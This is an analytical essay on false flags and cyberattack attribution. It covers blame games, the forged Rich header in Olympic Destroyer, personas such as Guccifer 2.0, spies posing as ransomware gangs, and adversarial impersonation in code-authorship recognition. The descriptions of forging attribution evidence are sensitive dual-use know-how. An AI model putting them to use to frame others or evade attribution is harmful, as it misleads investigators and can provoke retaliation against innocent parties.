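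*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can send signals about its ability to retaliate but can't attribute attacks with certainty. In one equilibrium, the defender does better by sending signals that make an attack more likely, which an earlier version of the paper (2019) calls "anti-deterrence". The defender benefits because it retaliates by mistake less often when real attacks are more common, and because it can draw attacks at times when it is well prepared. In the 2020 model, by contrast, changes that increase attacks nearly always leave the defender worse off.

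### Setting two others against each other

A third motive is to start a fight between the victim and the actor blamed for the attack. For example, Sandeep Baliga said in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that anyone who wants a war between the United States and China has "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it". Such a culprit gains from harm to both sides, so it wants the accused to hit back, and a sanction or public reprimand may not be enough for it.

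Israel's Operation Susannah, in 1954, was meant to turn Britain and the United States against Egypt. Britain was preparing to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal zone, and Israeli military intelligence wanted them to stay. In July, a network of Egyptian Jews working for Israel set off firebombs at a post office in Alexandria and at American libraries in Alexandria and Cairo. The planners hoped that Britain and the United States would blame the Muslim Brotherhood, communists or nationalists, and decide that Egypt was too unstable for the troops to leave. They were mainly hiding behind the usual suspects, since Egypt had several groups that might plausibly bomb Western buildings.

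Israel could gain from burning American libraries only through how others reacted, as with a negative cutoff. The operation collapsed on 23 July, when a bomb ignited early in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria. Egypt arrested most of the network and hanged two of its members, and Britain agreed to withdraw anyway.

Cold War strategists worried about the same motive on a much larger scale. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn discussed "catalytic war", in which a third country deliberately starts a war between two major powers. It might fire a nuclear missile at one of them and let the victim blame the other.

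In April 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator in arms talks with the United States, Vladimir Semenov, called for measures to make war through "provocative attack by a third party" less likely. His only concrete example was limits on where submarines with nuclear missiles could patrol, according to the notes to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, by his American counterpart, Smith. Missiles can usually be traced to the country that launched them, but this is less true of missiles launched from under the sea. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Henry Kissinger that summer that an agreement on provocative attack was "the major political fact" for Moscow. In 1971 the two governments signed a narrower agreement, which required each to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear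 explosion and could lead to nuclear war.

A forger can succeed in this way only if the victim is willing to act on the blame. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model that decision as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or not. A victim that doesn't know which will blame the attacker if the probability that it is vulnerable is more than

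(C − n) / (g + C).

Let g be the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C its loss from blaming one it can't hurt, and n its loss from doing nothing. If g is 2, C is 4 and n is 1, the victim will assign blame only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is above 0.5. If public anger raises n to 3, a probability of 0.17 is enough. A third party that wants to start a conflict should therefore choose an attack that enrages the public. It succeeds if the victim blames the wrong country and that country then finds it worthwhile to attack in return. An accident can have the same effect.

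In the 2020 model, better attribution can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on which errors it corrects, but in Edwards and colleagues' blame game it rarely helps the victim. Being caught doesn't hurt an attacker that isn't vulnerable, and the victim can deter a vulnerable one only by reducing its gain from attacking or increasing its loss from blame. However, the game leaves out the forger's choices. Edwards and colleagues mention false flags only to exclude them, and they use the term for a victim that blames someone it knows to be innocent.

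A provocateur may not need to hide. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, two countries each choose between an aggressive and a peaceful action, and neither knows how much the other dislikes conflict. A third player, an extremist connected with the first country, knows how much its leader dislikes conflict and can make a public provocation. Everybody knows who made the provocation and why, but it can still make both countries more aggressive because each expects the other to react.

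Provocation by an extremist works only if each side's aggression makes the other want to be aggressive too. If aggression makes the other side back down, the extremist has no influence. Silence can also increase the danger. The extremist stays silent when the first country's leader would be aggressive anyway, so the second country treats silence as a reason to be more aggressive. A false flag might add to the extremist's influence by making the two sides angry with each other, but the conflict depends on their existing fear.

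A forger can also start such a conflict without wanting to. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article in The National Interest, describes a hypothetical case in which Iranian hackers steal plans for an American fighter jet through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States blames China and cripples Chinese military networks for a week. China then attacks the power grid around Washington, and an American missile strike kills two dozen Chinese programmers. The article, written by the three researchers who built the 2020 model, uses this scenario to warn against automatic retaliation. The hackers in it wanted the plans and a way to avoid blame, so a war between two other countries doesn't prove that the culprit wanted one.

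### The guilty party that says it was framed

Once forgery is possible, anyone can claim that the evidence against them is forged. Israel did this over Operation Susannah in December 1954, when its prime minister, Moshe Sharett, told parliament that Egypt was holding a show trial of Jews on false charges. In 2005, Israel publicly honoured surviving members of the network behind the operation.

A denial is not evidence either way if guilty and innocent suspects are equally likely to make it. It can still help a guilty suspect by changing what the defender believes about forgery. In the two-suspect example, a guilty A doesn't have to prove that B planted the clue this time. It only has to persuade the defender that B plants it more than 87.5% of the time, which lowers the defender's estimate of the probability that A is guilty to below 0.75.

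China's reputation for hacking has long made it easy to blame for attacks, but has also made it easier for China to claim that it was framed. In the early 2000s, intruders broke into American military networks and took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and designs for a NASA Mars orbiter. Investigators traced these attacks, known as Titan Rain, to internet addresses in China. Kellogg Insight reports that experts suspected the Chinese government, but that the culprits could have been Chinese civilians acting on their own or another country that had made China look responsible.

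GhostNet, a spying operation that researchers at the Information Warfare Monitor uncovered in 2009, raised the same question. It had infected government and commercial networks around the world, as well as computers in the Dalai Lama's offices, and the researchers also traced it to China. The Tibetan targets fitted the Chinese government's interests, but the researchers allowed that another state might have operated from China, "perhaps in an effort to deliberately mislead observers". The Chinese government denied involvement. A careful mimic could have used the same location and chosen the same targets, but no one has produced evidence that there was one.

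Baliga and colleagues argue that fear of false flags helps explain why the United States seemed so reluctant to retaliate in both cases. They quote the security scholars Peter Singer and Allan Friedman, who observed that because people readily blame Beijing, hackers elsewhere have a reason to take over Chinese computers, and Chinese hackers can deny responsibility.

Doubt about who was guilty is only one possible explanation for American restraint. Edwards and colleagues note that people in or close to the US government described its ability to locate the source of attacks as excellent, sometimes down to an urban neighbourhood. The United States still held back after Chinese hackers stole the personal data of 21.5 million federal employees. In their account, governments often tolerate attacks because they have no suitable response. Answering commercial espionage in kind, for example, would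 make it look legitimate. If that explains much of the American restraint, China's excuse mattered less than it appears to in the 2020 model.

China has published a detailed reply to the accusations in the more recent case of Volt Typhoon. Microsoft reported in May 2023 that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In a February 2024 advisory, American security agencies said the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They concluded, partly because the targets made little sense for ordinary spying, that it was preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a crisis. The intruders worked through hijacked routers and mostly used software already on the victims' systems.

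China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center answered with three reports in 2024. In the first, published in April, the center said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power, and cited internet addresses that a security company had connected with the gang. It accused American agencies of inventing the link to the Chinese state to get more money from Congress. In the third report, published in October, it pointed to Marble, a CIA tool whose code WikiLeaks had published in 2017. Marble disguises the text inside malicious software, and its code included samples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi.

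Marble is evidence that the CIA could have planted foreign-language clues, but not that it did so here. The Volt Typhoon intruders used little software of their own, which left few places to plant such clues. The ransomware theory fits the behaviour poorly, since a gang that makes its money from ransoms has little reason to stay hidden inside a water utility for years. The American case is also incomplete, because the public advisories describe the group's techniques at length but reveal little about how the agencies connected it to the Chinese government. Outsiders have to take that connection largely on trust.

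The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December had apparently linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission. The account is anonymous and the remarks were ambiguous, but together with the choice of targets and the years of quiet access, they make the American explanation considerably more likely than the Chinese one.

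## The forged evidence in the 2018 Olympic Destroyer attack

The Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, opened on the evening of 9 February 2018. Around the start of the ceremony, the Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the venue, display monitors shut down and the official website went offline. Many people couldn't print their tickets, and some seats stayed empty. Technicians restored everything within about 12 hours. On 11 February the organisers confirmed a cyberattack but wouldn't discuss who was behind it.

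The next day Mercer and Rascagneres, researchers at Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of the malware, which they named Olympic Destroyer. It was a worm with two main parts. One collected passwords from an infected computer, built a new copy of the worm containing them, and used them to get into other computers on the network. The other, the wiper, overwrote files on shared drives, deleted backups, disabled Windows services and shut the computer down. The researchers found no sign that the worm sent stolen files to anyone, and concluded that its purpose was disruption.

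Each copy of the worm carried the names and passwords of computers it had already passed through, so analysts could compare copies and trace the worm back to where it began. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, identifies at least three starting points: Atos, a French IT company; ski resort hotels; and the organisers' own network. One of the resorts was a Kaspersky client, and the worm stopped its ski gates and lifts. A couple of hours before the ceremony, the attackers had released the worm on the server that ran the gates and lifts, so Kaspersky ruled out collateral damage.

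### Clues to three countries

Within days of the attack, researchers had found reasons to blame China, North Korea and Russia. Many of these came from software that measures how much of a new program also occurs in known malware. The software measures the overlap exactly, but an analyst still has to interpret it. Recorded Future, an American intelligence company, warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (14 February 2018) that an analyst who accepts small enough overlaps can build a coherent case against any of the three countries.

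Intezer, an Israeli company that specialises in comparing code, found the clues pointing to China. According to Cisco Talos, Intezer found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password stealer used by APT3, a Chinese hacking group. But APT3 had built its tool from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download for free, so the overlap could have arisen without a Chinese attacker or a forger. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. This match is harder to explain, and Talos did not resolve it.

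The North Korean clues pointed to Lazarus, the group widely blamed for the attack on Sony Pictures, and to Bluenoroff, its bank-robbing offshoot. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and the thieves who attacked a bank in Bangladesh in 2016 had used one called evtchk.bat. Its wiper, like Bluenoroff's, overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, which Talos had seen nowhere else. Kaspersky thought this a weak link because Bluenoroff's version went on to rename and delete each file. The British company BAE Systems had published both the file names and the wiping code in 2016, so anyone could have copied them.

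Another similarity, which looked odd on closer inspection, was that Lazarus and Olympic Destroyer both hid parts of their programs behind a password that had to come from outside. Lazarus used passwords of 30 characters or more and never stored them in the malware, so an analyst who obtained the file couldn't open it. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the worm carried it because it had to spread without anyone there to type it in, so the password protected almost nothing.

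The main Russian clue was a resemblance to NotPetya, a worm that had crippled computers in Ukraine in June 2017 and then spread around the world. Both used the same legitimate Windows tools to move between computers and passed stolen passwords between their parts in the same way. Olympic Destroyer also contained four data structures from publicly available code for EternalBlue, a method NotPetya had used to break into Windows computers. It loaded them into memory but never used them. Talos thought the author had probably left them as a trap for analysts, though they could also have been remnants of an abandoned feature.

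In hindsight, the similarities to NotPetya seem more likely to be remnants than planted clues. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) lists two men accused of writing parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. If the charge is true, the resemblance was genuine, and attackers trying to escape blame would not have planted it. Analysts who knew that someone was planting clues had good reason to distrust this one too. Besides implicating North Korea, the forgery therefore helped the culprits by making real evidence against them look forged.

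### The Rich header

On 13 February Kaspersky found a far more impressive link to Lazarus. When programmers build a Windows program with Microsoft's tools, a compiler turns each source file into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one file. Near the start of that file, the linker also writes a short record of the tools used. Researchers call this record the Rich header, after the word "Rich" near its end. Microsoft has never documented it.

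Kaspersky explained the format in a second report, on 8 March. Each entry has one number that identifies a tool and its version, and another that counts the pieces the tool produced. For example, a program made from three C++ source files has an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of 3. The linker scrambles the entries with a checksum that it stores at the end of the header, so anyone who knows the format can unscramble them.

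A match across several of the versions and counts in the header suggests that two programs came from the same developers, though the header doesn't name them. The header in the Olympic wiper was identical to the one in Bluenoroff's malware. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports that no other file known to the company, malicious or harmless, had the same header.

Coincidence could therefore hardly explain the match, but, as with the planted code in the two-suspect example, deliberate copying could.

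Kaspersky has given two versions of its reaction. In its technical report of 8 March, it said the match seemed "too good to be true" and felt like a false flag from the beginning. In a press release a day later, it said its researchers had first concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then changed their minds because the motive and other evidence didn't fit. North Korea had little reason to wreck a ceremony that its leader's sister was attending.

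### How the match fell apart

A Rich header can be checked against the program that contains it. The header in the Olympic wiper listed code from Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset of the late 1990s, and some slightly newer Windows libraries. That list was accurate for the Bluenoroff program but not for the wiper, which referred to mscoree.dll, a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. The wiper's start-up code also contained a function in a form that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

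Kaspersky then worked out what the real header should have looked like. Its researchers reconstructed the wiper's source code from the finished program and built it again with Visual Studio 2010. The result was almost identical to the wiper, except for the header:

| Entry | Header found in the wiper | Header of the rebuilt program |
|---|---|---|
| Main toolset | Visual Studio 6 | Visual Studio 2010 |
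| Pieces of C code | 11 | 58 |
| Pieces of C++ code | 3 | 14 |
| Pieces of assembly code | 5 | 8 |
| Imported functions | 77 | 99 |

The wiper's header listed code that the wiper didn't contain and left out the tools that had built it. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Bluenoroff sample. That would have been easy, since the header is about 80 bytes long and Windows ignores it when running a program.

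Rascagnères and Mercer (2018), in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, examined the same files and also concluded that somebody had pasted in the Rich header. They took the older toolset to be Visual Studio 2003, whereas Kaspersky attributed the 2003 entry to the added Windows libraries. Both dated the wiper's real tools to 2010. Rascagnères and Mercer called the forgery strange because tools that compare code generally ignore the header. Vitaly Kamluk, who led Kaspersky's research in the Asia-Pacific region, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The attackers expected that someone would find it and that nobody could prove it false.

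The attackers seem to have forgotten the false header once. On the day of the attack, somebody in France uploaded another version of the wiper, with a genuine header, to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. According to its internal timestamp, the attackers compiled this version at 10:42 GMT, well over an hour after the attack on the hotels had begun. It lacked the original's 60-minute wait before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers wanted faster results with the ceremony only minutes away, and in their hurry left out the false header.

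The timing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) is consistent with this. Prosecutors say the attackers launched the wiper on the network of an IT company serving the Games at about 7:42 p.m. in Korea (10:42 GMT). The indictment doesn't name the company, but if it was Atos, which is French, that would explain an upload from France. Timestamps can be forged as easily as headers, so this is only supporting evidence, and the case against the original header doesn't depend on it.

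A more careful forger could have defeated Kaspersky's main test by building the wiper with Visual Studio 6. The header would then have matched the tools, although its counts would probably have differed from Bluenoroff's. A check for internal contradictions catches forgers who alter one piece of evidence and neglect the others, but evidence that passes the check may still be forged.

The contradiction shows only that someone copied the header. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have framed itself so that investigators would find the forgery and clear it. The company thought this unlikely, because Lazarus would have had to guess how closely researchers would look and had no sensible motive for the attack. Igor Soumenkov, the Kaspersky researcher who spotted the mismatch, told a conference that the team had "100% confidence" it wasn't Lazarus, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's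 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018), but the header alone can't justify that much certainty.

### The trail to Russian military intelligence

Private researchers had much weaker evidence of who carried out the attack than of the forgery. Kaspersky examined an infected server at one of the hotels and found that it had repeatedly contacted a server in Argentina. A Bulgarian reseller had sold the Argentine server on 10 October 2017 to a customer with an encrypted email account and a Norwegian internet address belonging to NordVPN, a service that hides its users' locations. Other records led to a web domain with a Microsoft-like name, a hosting company called MonoVM, and a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended.

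Kaspersky also connected the worm with a series of emails that Olympic organisations had been receiving since December. The sender of one posed as South Korea's counterterrorism centre. The attached Word documents were full of gibberish, with a prompt to press a button that would let the attackers in. The hidden script in these documents closely resembled a backdoor found on the network of one of the worm's victims. One document also contained a stray reference to a NordVPN settings file, though Kaspersky gave this little weight.

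A Russian-speaking group called Sofacy, better known as Fancy Bear, had used both NordVPN and MonoVM. But anyone with bitcoin could use these services, and Kaspersky didn't accuse the group. American prosecutors later charged members of a different group, Sandworm. The clue was still close. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, notes that researchers attribute Fancy Bear to the GRU, the Russian military intelligence agency that Sandworm also belongs to.

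The first American account appeared in late February 2018, during the Games. In a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald (2018), two anonymous US officials said that the GRU had hacked several hundred Olympic computers and tried to make the intrusion look North Korean, partly by using North Korean internet addresses. The story also named the GRU unit thought to be responsible. The accusation was unofficial, and the office of the director of national intelligence declined to comment. The story did not establish whether this access had caused the trouble at the ceremony.

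Schneier (2018), in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, pointed out that outsiders couldn't verify the claim that Russians were behind the attack because the evidence was classified. Kaspersky complained more harshly that articles based on anonymous sources only spread rumours. The claim later matched the criminal charges, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies could have confirmed it at the time.

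On 15 October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. The Justice Department announced the charges four days later, and Britain also publicly blamed the GRU. Prosecutors accused Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer, and three of the other officers of working on deceptive emails connected with the Games.

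The indictment alleges that in the months before the attack, the attackers studied Lazarus malware, including its wipers, in order to imitate it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they were inside the IT company's network by 21 December 2017. In late January they collected passwords from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers. On 9 February they uploaded the worm at about 6:24 p.m. Korean time and launched the wiper 78 minutes later. They also attacked 30 of the organising committee's computers. Soon afterwards they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the attack.

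The prosecutors presented the campaign as a response to the International Olympic Committee's decision on 5 December 2017 to bar Russians from competing under their flag because of state-sponsored doping. However, they dated the start of preparations for the email campaign to early November and for the worm to 4 December, the day before the ban. The Argentine server predated both. Russia still had a grievance and could expect the ban well before December, because the doping scandal had been running for years and had already kept 111 Russian athletes out of the 2016 Summer Games.

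The evidence that someone forged the link to Lazarus is public, and anyone who has the two programs can repeat the test, but most of the evidence against the GRU is not public. Kaspersky gave names and parts of addresses to law enforcement but didn't publish them. The indictment gives dates, times and individual names, but it doesn't explain how investigators learned that the accused had studied Lazarus malware or used the Moscow server. Talos had already observed in February 2018 that organisations with intercepted communications or informants may be the least willing to share what they know.

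A trial would force prosecutors to reveal more, but all six defendants were living in Russia, and the law presumes them innocent. The charges are still more convincing than the anonymous briefing of 2018 because they contain many details that could be shown to be wrong. The 10:42 timestamp is consistent with the charges, but Kaspersky had published it more than two years earlier, so it isn't fully independent support.

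### What the forgery achieved

The false trail confused private researchers for about a month. On 26 February Talos still considered the evidence contradictory, and when Kaspersky presented its findings on 8 March, authorities had not identified any suspects, according to SBS's *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. The Rich header, the most elaborate part of the forgery, contributed little to the public confusion because Kaspersky published the match and its refutation together. Cruder clues misled people in February, and some of those, such as the Mimikatz code, were probably not planted.

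The number of clues also exposed the forgery. Recorded Future suggested a false flag only five days after the attack, because the code pointed to groups that had no reason to work together. North Korea's long record of hacking made it a believable suspect in general, but not an especially believable saboteur of these Games. Russia had both a hacking record and a motive.

American intelligence agencies appear to have already linked the intrusion to the GRU. According to the report quoted in the Washington Post, the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers in early February. If that is accurate, a forged header in the wiper could hardly have changed the agencies' view of who was on the network.

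The charges came two years and eight months after the attack, but the forgery probably didn't cause the delay. The same indictment covers two attacks that prosecutors took longer to bring charges over. NotPetya took more than three years, and a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took almost five.

### What the attackers wanted

The Justice Department says the attackers wanted to escape blame. According to the indictment, they also disguised parts of the code and sent their commands through a rented server in France, which is consistent with that aim. Kamluk noticed that they had not cleaned up after themselves and had left the malware easy to find, which fits less well. But a false trail works only if investigators discover it, so the attackers may have carefully hidden their connections to Russia and left the wiper where investigators would find it.

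Recorded Future and Talos thought the attackers might have wanted to confuse the evidence in general. Talos warned that a guilty country could then deny responsibility by citing honest researchers' mistakes. The many conflicting clues support this reading, but less than they seem to, because hackers constantly borrow one another's tools. Palo Alto Networks writes that the attackers framed Chinese as well as North Korean groups. The published evidence that they framed Chinese groups is thin, and the indictment names only Lazarus as a group they imitated.

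The attack may also have been practice, but that is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's own account that the attackers rebuilt the wiper during the operation to make it act faster. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware* raised the possibility that the hackers were trying to improve their methods of deception. Kaspersky noted that they had administrators' passwords and could have done far more damage, and Kamluk speculated that they were preparing another campaign. Later in 2018 Kaspersky found the same attackers active against organisations in Europe that protect against chemical and biological threats, but this shows only that they kept working, as any military unit would.

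There are two other suggestions for why the forgery pointed to North Korea. Kaspersky had reported a year earlier that Lazarus planted clues pointing to Russia during attacks on banks, so the Olympic forgery could have been retaliation. Schneier doubted that anger over doping explained the choice of North Korea. He guessed that Russia wanted to disrupt relations between the two Koreas and the United States, but admitted that he didn't know. No direct evidence supports either idea.

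Escaping blame is the best supported of these motives, though it needn't have been the only one. The second wiper suggests that the forgery mattered less to the attackers than causing damage quickly. When time ran short, they made the damage come sooner and left out the false header.

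## Hijacked servers, borrowed personas and imitated code

The Olympic Destroyer attackers copied a header and a few habits from Lazarus, but they never claimed to be Lazarus or used its servers. A mimic can take less, such as a few words in the imitated group's language, or much more, including the tools and servers that group is using at the time. Taking more usually requires more effort, and investigators need different evidence to detect it.

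*Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) reviews the clues that investigators relied on and gives examples of attackers tampering with many of them. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade both worked for Kaspersky, and some of their evidence came from private reports, so outsiders can't check all of it.

### Foreign words and false timestamps

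Most Windows programs record when they were compiled. With enough samples from one group, analysts can work out its office hours and guess its time zone. Programs also contain leftover text, such as messages in the programmer's native language or the names of folders on their computer. An attacker can easily change any of this.

Cloud Atlas, a group exposed in 2014, spied mainly on Russian officials. Its malware for BlackBerry phones contained Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen", and its Android version contained Hindi. The group connected through hijacked home routers, mostly in South Korea. Clues pointing to so many countries made researchers suspicious. The group's bait documents and compression code closely matched those of an older group, probably from Eastern Europe. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade thought the foreign text might have been a deliberate distraction, but it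 could also have come with borrowed code.

Duqu 2.0, a spying program that infected Kaspersky, contained the words "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of a Chinese officer whom the United States had indicted in 2014. An investigator who searched for the phrase online might have blamed China. But parts of the program were built like the original Duqu, and the officer's group would have needed the original's source code to write them.

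An attacker with more money can produce genuine clues of this kind. Maurer told The Cipher Brief that a state could use hackers who are skilled in another country's language and keyboards, or who work only during that country's office hours. Comparing the clues would then reveal no contradiction.

### A Romanian who struggled with Romanian

A public persona takes more effort because someone has to play the part. Lazarus used personas that existed only for one attack, such as the "Guardians of Peace", who took credit for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Nobody had heard of them before, so suspicion soon returned to North Korea. The Russian group Fancy Bear is thought to have used a more convincing persona in 2015, when it took a French television network off the air as the "CyberCaliphate", supposedly supporters of Islamic State. Islamic State was already notorious, which made the story believable,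 but the CyberCaliphate's website was in a block of internet addresses that Fancy Bear had used.

The best-known persona appeared during the 2016 American election campaign. On 14 June the Democratic National Committee announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. The next day someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 started a blog, posted some of the stolen documents and said he had acted alone. He took his name from Guccifer, a real Romanian hacker who was then in American custody. Within a week he told the news site Motherboard that he was Romanian too. When the reporter switched to Romanian, Guccifer 2.0's answers became short and full of mistakes.

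The documents also contained Cyrillic characters and Russian language settings. Huntress' *What is a false flag in cybersecurity?* treats such traces as evidence of the deception, but they were weak evidence by themselves. One user name was the first name and patronymic of Felix Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police, and a forger trying to frame Russia might have chosen the same name.

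In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking and leaks. They alleged that on 15 June 2016, officers used a server in Moscow to look up English phrases, including "worldwide known", that appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post about two hours later. Those searches would be much harder to explain away than a user name, but the prosecutors haven't published the underlying records, and the case has never gone to trial.

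Investigators had named Russia before Guccifer 2.0 appeared. He could be useful without fooling them, because he gave people who doubted their findings someone else to blame. In August 2016 Roger Stone, an ally of Donald Trump, published an article arguing that Guccifer 2.0, not Russia, had done the hacking.

### Spies behind a ransomware brand

An attacker who poses as an existing criminal group also borrows that group's track record. Chaos, a ransomware gang active since 2025, had claimed 36 victims by late March 2026. It runs an affiliate programme, in which other criminals carry out attacks under its name.

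Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) describes what at first looked like an ordinary Chaos attack early that year. The attackers contacted employees through Microsoft Teams, persuaded them to share their screens and had them type their passwords into text files. They then installed remote-access programs, stole data and emailed a ransom demand. An entry appeared on Chaos's leak site, and the attackers later published data there that the victim confirmed was real.

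Rapid7, a security company, concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were MuddyWater, a group tied to Iran's intelligence ministry. The attackers had signed their malware with a certificate in the name of "Donald Gay", which researchers had already linked to MuddyWater, and had used an internet domain connected with the group. They also handled the extortion badly. They apparently encrypted no files, and they told employees to look on their computers for a note that wasn't there.

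The behaviour is weaker evidence than the certificate, because some criminals steal data without encrypting anything and Chaos's usual affiliates also pose as technical support. But two groups can share a certificate because they bought it from the same supplier. MuddyWater may also have been a real Chaos affiliate, since someone with access to Chaos's site published the data. In that case the Chaos label was accurate and concealed only the affiliate's identity.

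To keep up the disguise, the attackers had to negotiate and publish as criminals would, but Rapid7 suggests it may have kept the victim busy with the ransom while remote-access programs remained on its network. Investigators had publicly linked MuddyWater to an earlier operation that used another gang, Qilin, and Rapid7 thinks this may be why MuddyWater chose Chaos. The security company NCC Group described the same case in June. It also reported that Chinese, Russian and North Korean state groups had used ransomware as cover, according to Palmer (2026) in *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage*.

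### Another programmer's style

A programmer's habits can identify him even in unsigned code. Programmers differ in layout (such as spacing and brackets), vocabulary (such as variable names) and structure (such as the kind of loop they use to repeat an action). Recognition software converts each file into a long list of numbers that measure these features. After training on files by known authors, it scores each candidate as the possible author of a new file and picks the one with the highest score.

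In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) tested how easily someone could mislead such software. They rebuilt two leading recognition programs and trained them on C++ code by 204 entrants in a Google programming contest. All the entrants had solved the same eight problems, so the programs couldn't identify people by subject matter. When tested on a problem left out of their training, the two programs named the right author for 90% and 88% of the files.

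They excluded layout because it is too easy to change. A version that used layout alone recognised 27.5% of authors, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had tidied the files.

Their attack rewrote a file in small steps that didn't change what the program did, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. It checked the candidates' scores after trying a change and searched for a series of changes that would move the scores in the right direction. The attacker needed to see the scores, but didn't need to know how the recognition software worked.

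| What the attacker tried to do | Software using vocabulary and structure | Software using vocabulary only |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid recognition | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Pass as a chosen programmer, with two samples of that person's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Pass as a chosen programmer, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| Pass as a chosen programmer, with samples but without seeing the scores | 52% | Not tested |

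The impersonation results come from 20 of the programmers, each imitating the other 19. Most impersonations changed no more than about ten lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Fifteen students and professionals tried to tell altered files from originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition may still get an innocent person blamed, because the software always picks someone from its list. If it doesn't pick the real author, it picks one of the other 203.

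These results apply to short programs by single authors. Malware often has several authors and is usually available only in compiled form, which removes much of their style. The experiment tested whether the forgeries fooled software. Its 15 human participants judged whether somebody had altered the code, not who wrote it, so a colleague who knew the supposed author's work might have done better. Quiring and colleagues still considered the two methods dangerous to use in practice, because anyone could exploit them to make false accusations.

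### Another group's tools and servers

A mimic can also use somebody else's actual malware. Turla, a spying group that Estonian and Czech authorities connect with Russia's FSB security service, did this in November 2012, when investigators were about to discover it on a European victim's network. According to Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, Turla installed Quarian, a rare piece of Chinese malware, and deleted its own. Quarian reported to a server in Beijing that Turla didn't control, so it was useless to Turla except as a decoy. The investigators spent many hours following it.

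In 2015, attackers targeting Peruvian institutions signed their malware with the same stolen certificate that Stuxnet's makers had used. The certificate had expired years before, so Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no reason to use it except to shift the blame. The clumsiness of the malware gave the attackers away, but nobody has explained how they obtained the certificate.

By 2018 Turla had taken over parts of an Iranian spying operation. The NSA (2019), the American signals intelligence agency, described the takeover in an advisory produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Turla acquired two very likely Iranian spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus, and the secret keys needed to control them. It tested them on networks it had already entered with its own software, then used them against new victims. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in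 at least 35 countries for an Iranian back door, and got into some networks through the copies it found.

Turla also broke into the Iranian hackers' own systems. It copied their victim lists, passwords and records of what they typed, and used their control panels to send its own software to victims. The Iranians were almost certainly unaware of this. Turla's scanning for back doors supports that conclusion, since a partner could have asked where they were.

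The advisory attributes all this to Turla's "own intelligence requirements" and never says that Turla wanted to frame Iran. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, was less consistent in his public comments. Silicon UK's *Russian Cyber-Spies ‘Hijacked Iranian Attack Infrastructure’* reports him as saying that Turla was not deliberately trying to frame anyone and that this was an "opportunistic operation". But BusinessLIVE's *Russian group hijacked Iranian cyber unit ‘to hack global targets’* (2019) quotes him as saying that Turla did it to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them", which would be hiding behind the usual suspect.

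Evidence from one victim in the Middle East suggests that Turla was more likely seeking access than planting a false flag. Symantec's *Waterbug* (2019), whose title is another name for Turla, reports that the Iranian group had been on the victim's network since November 2017. On 12 January 2018, one of the Iranian servers sent a computer there a heavily modified password stealer that Symantec had otherwise seen only in a Turla attack. On the same day, Turla infected two more computers with its own tools, apparently without using Iranian servers. A group carrying out a planned false flag would be unlikely to do that. Symantec thought Turla might have used the Iranian servers to get in, or taken an unplanned chance to cause confusion.

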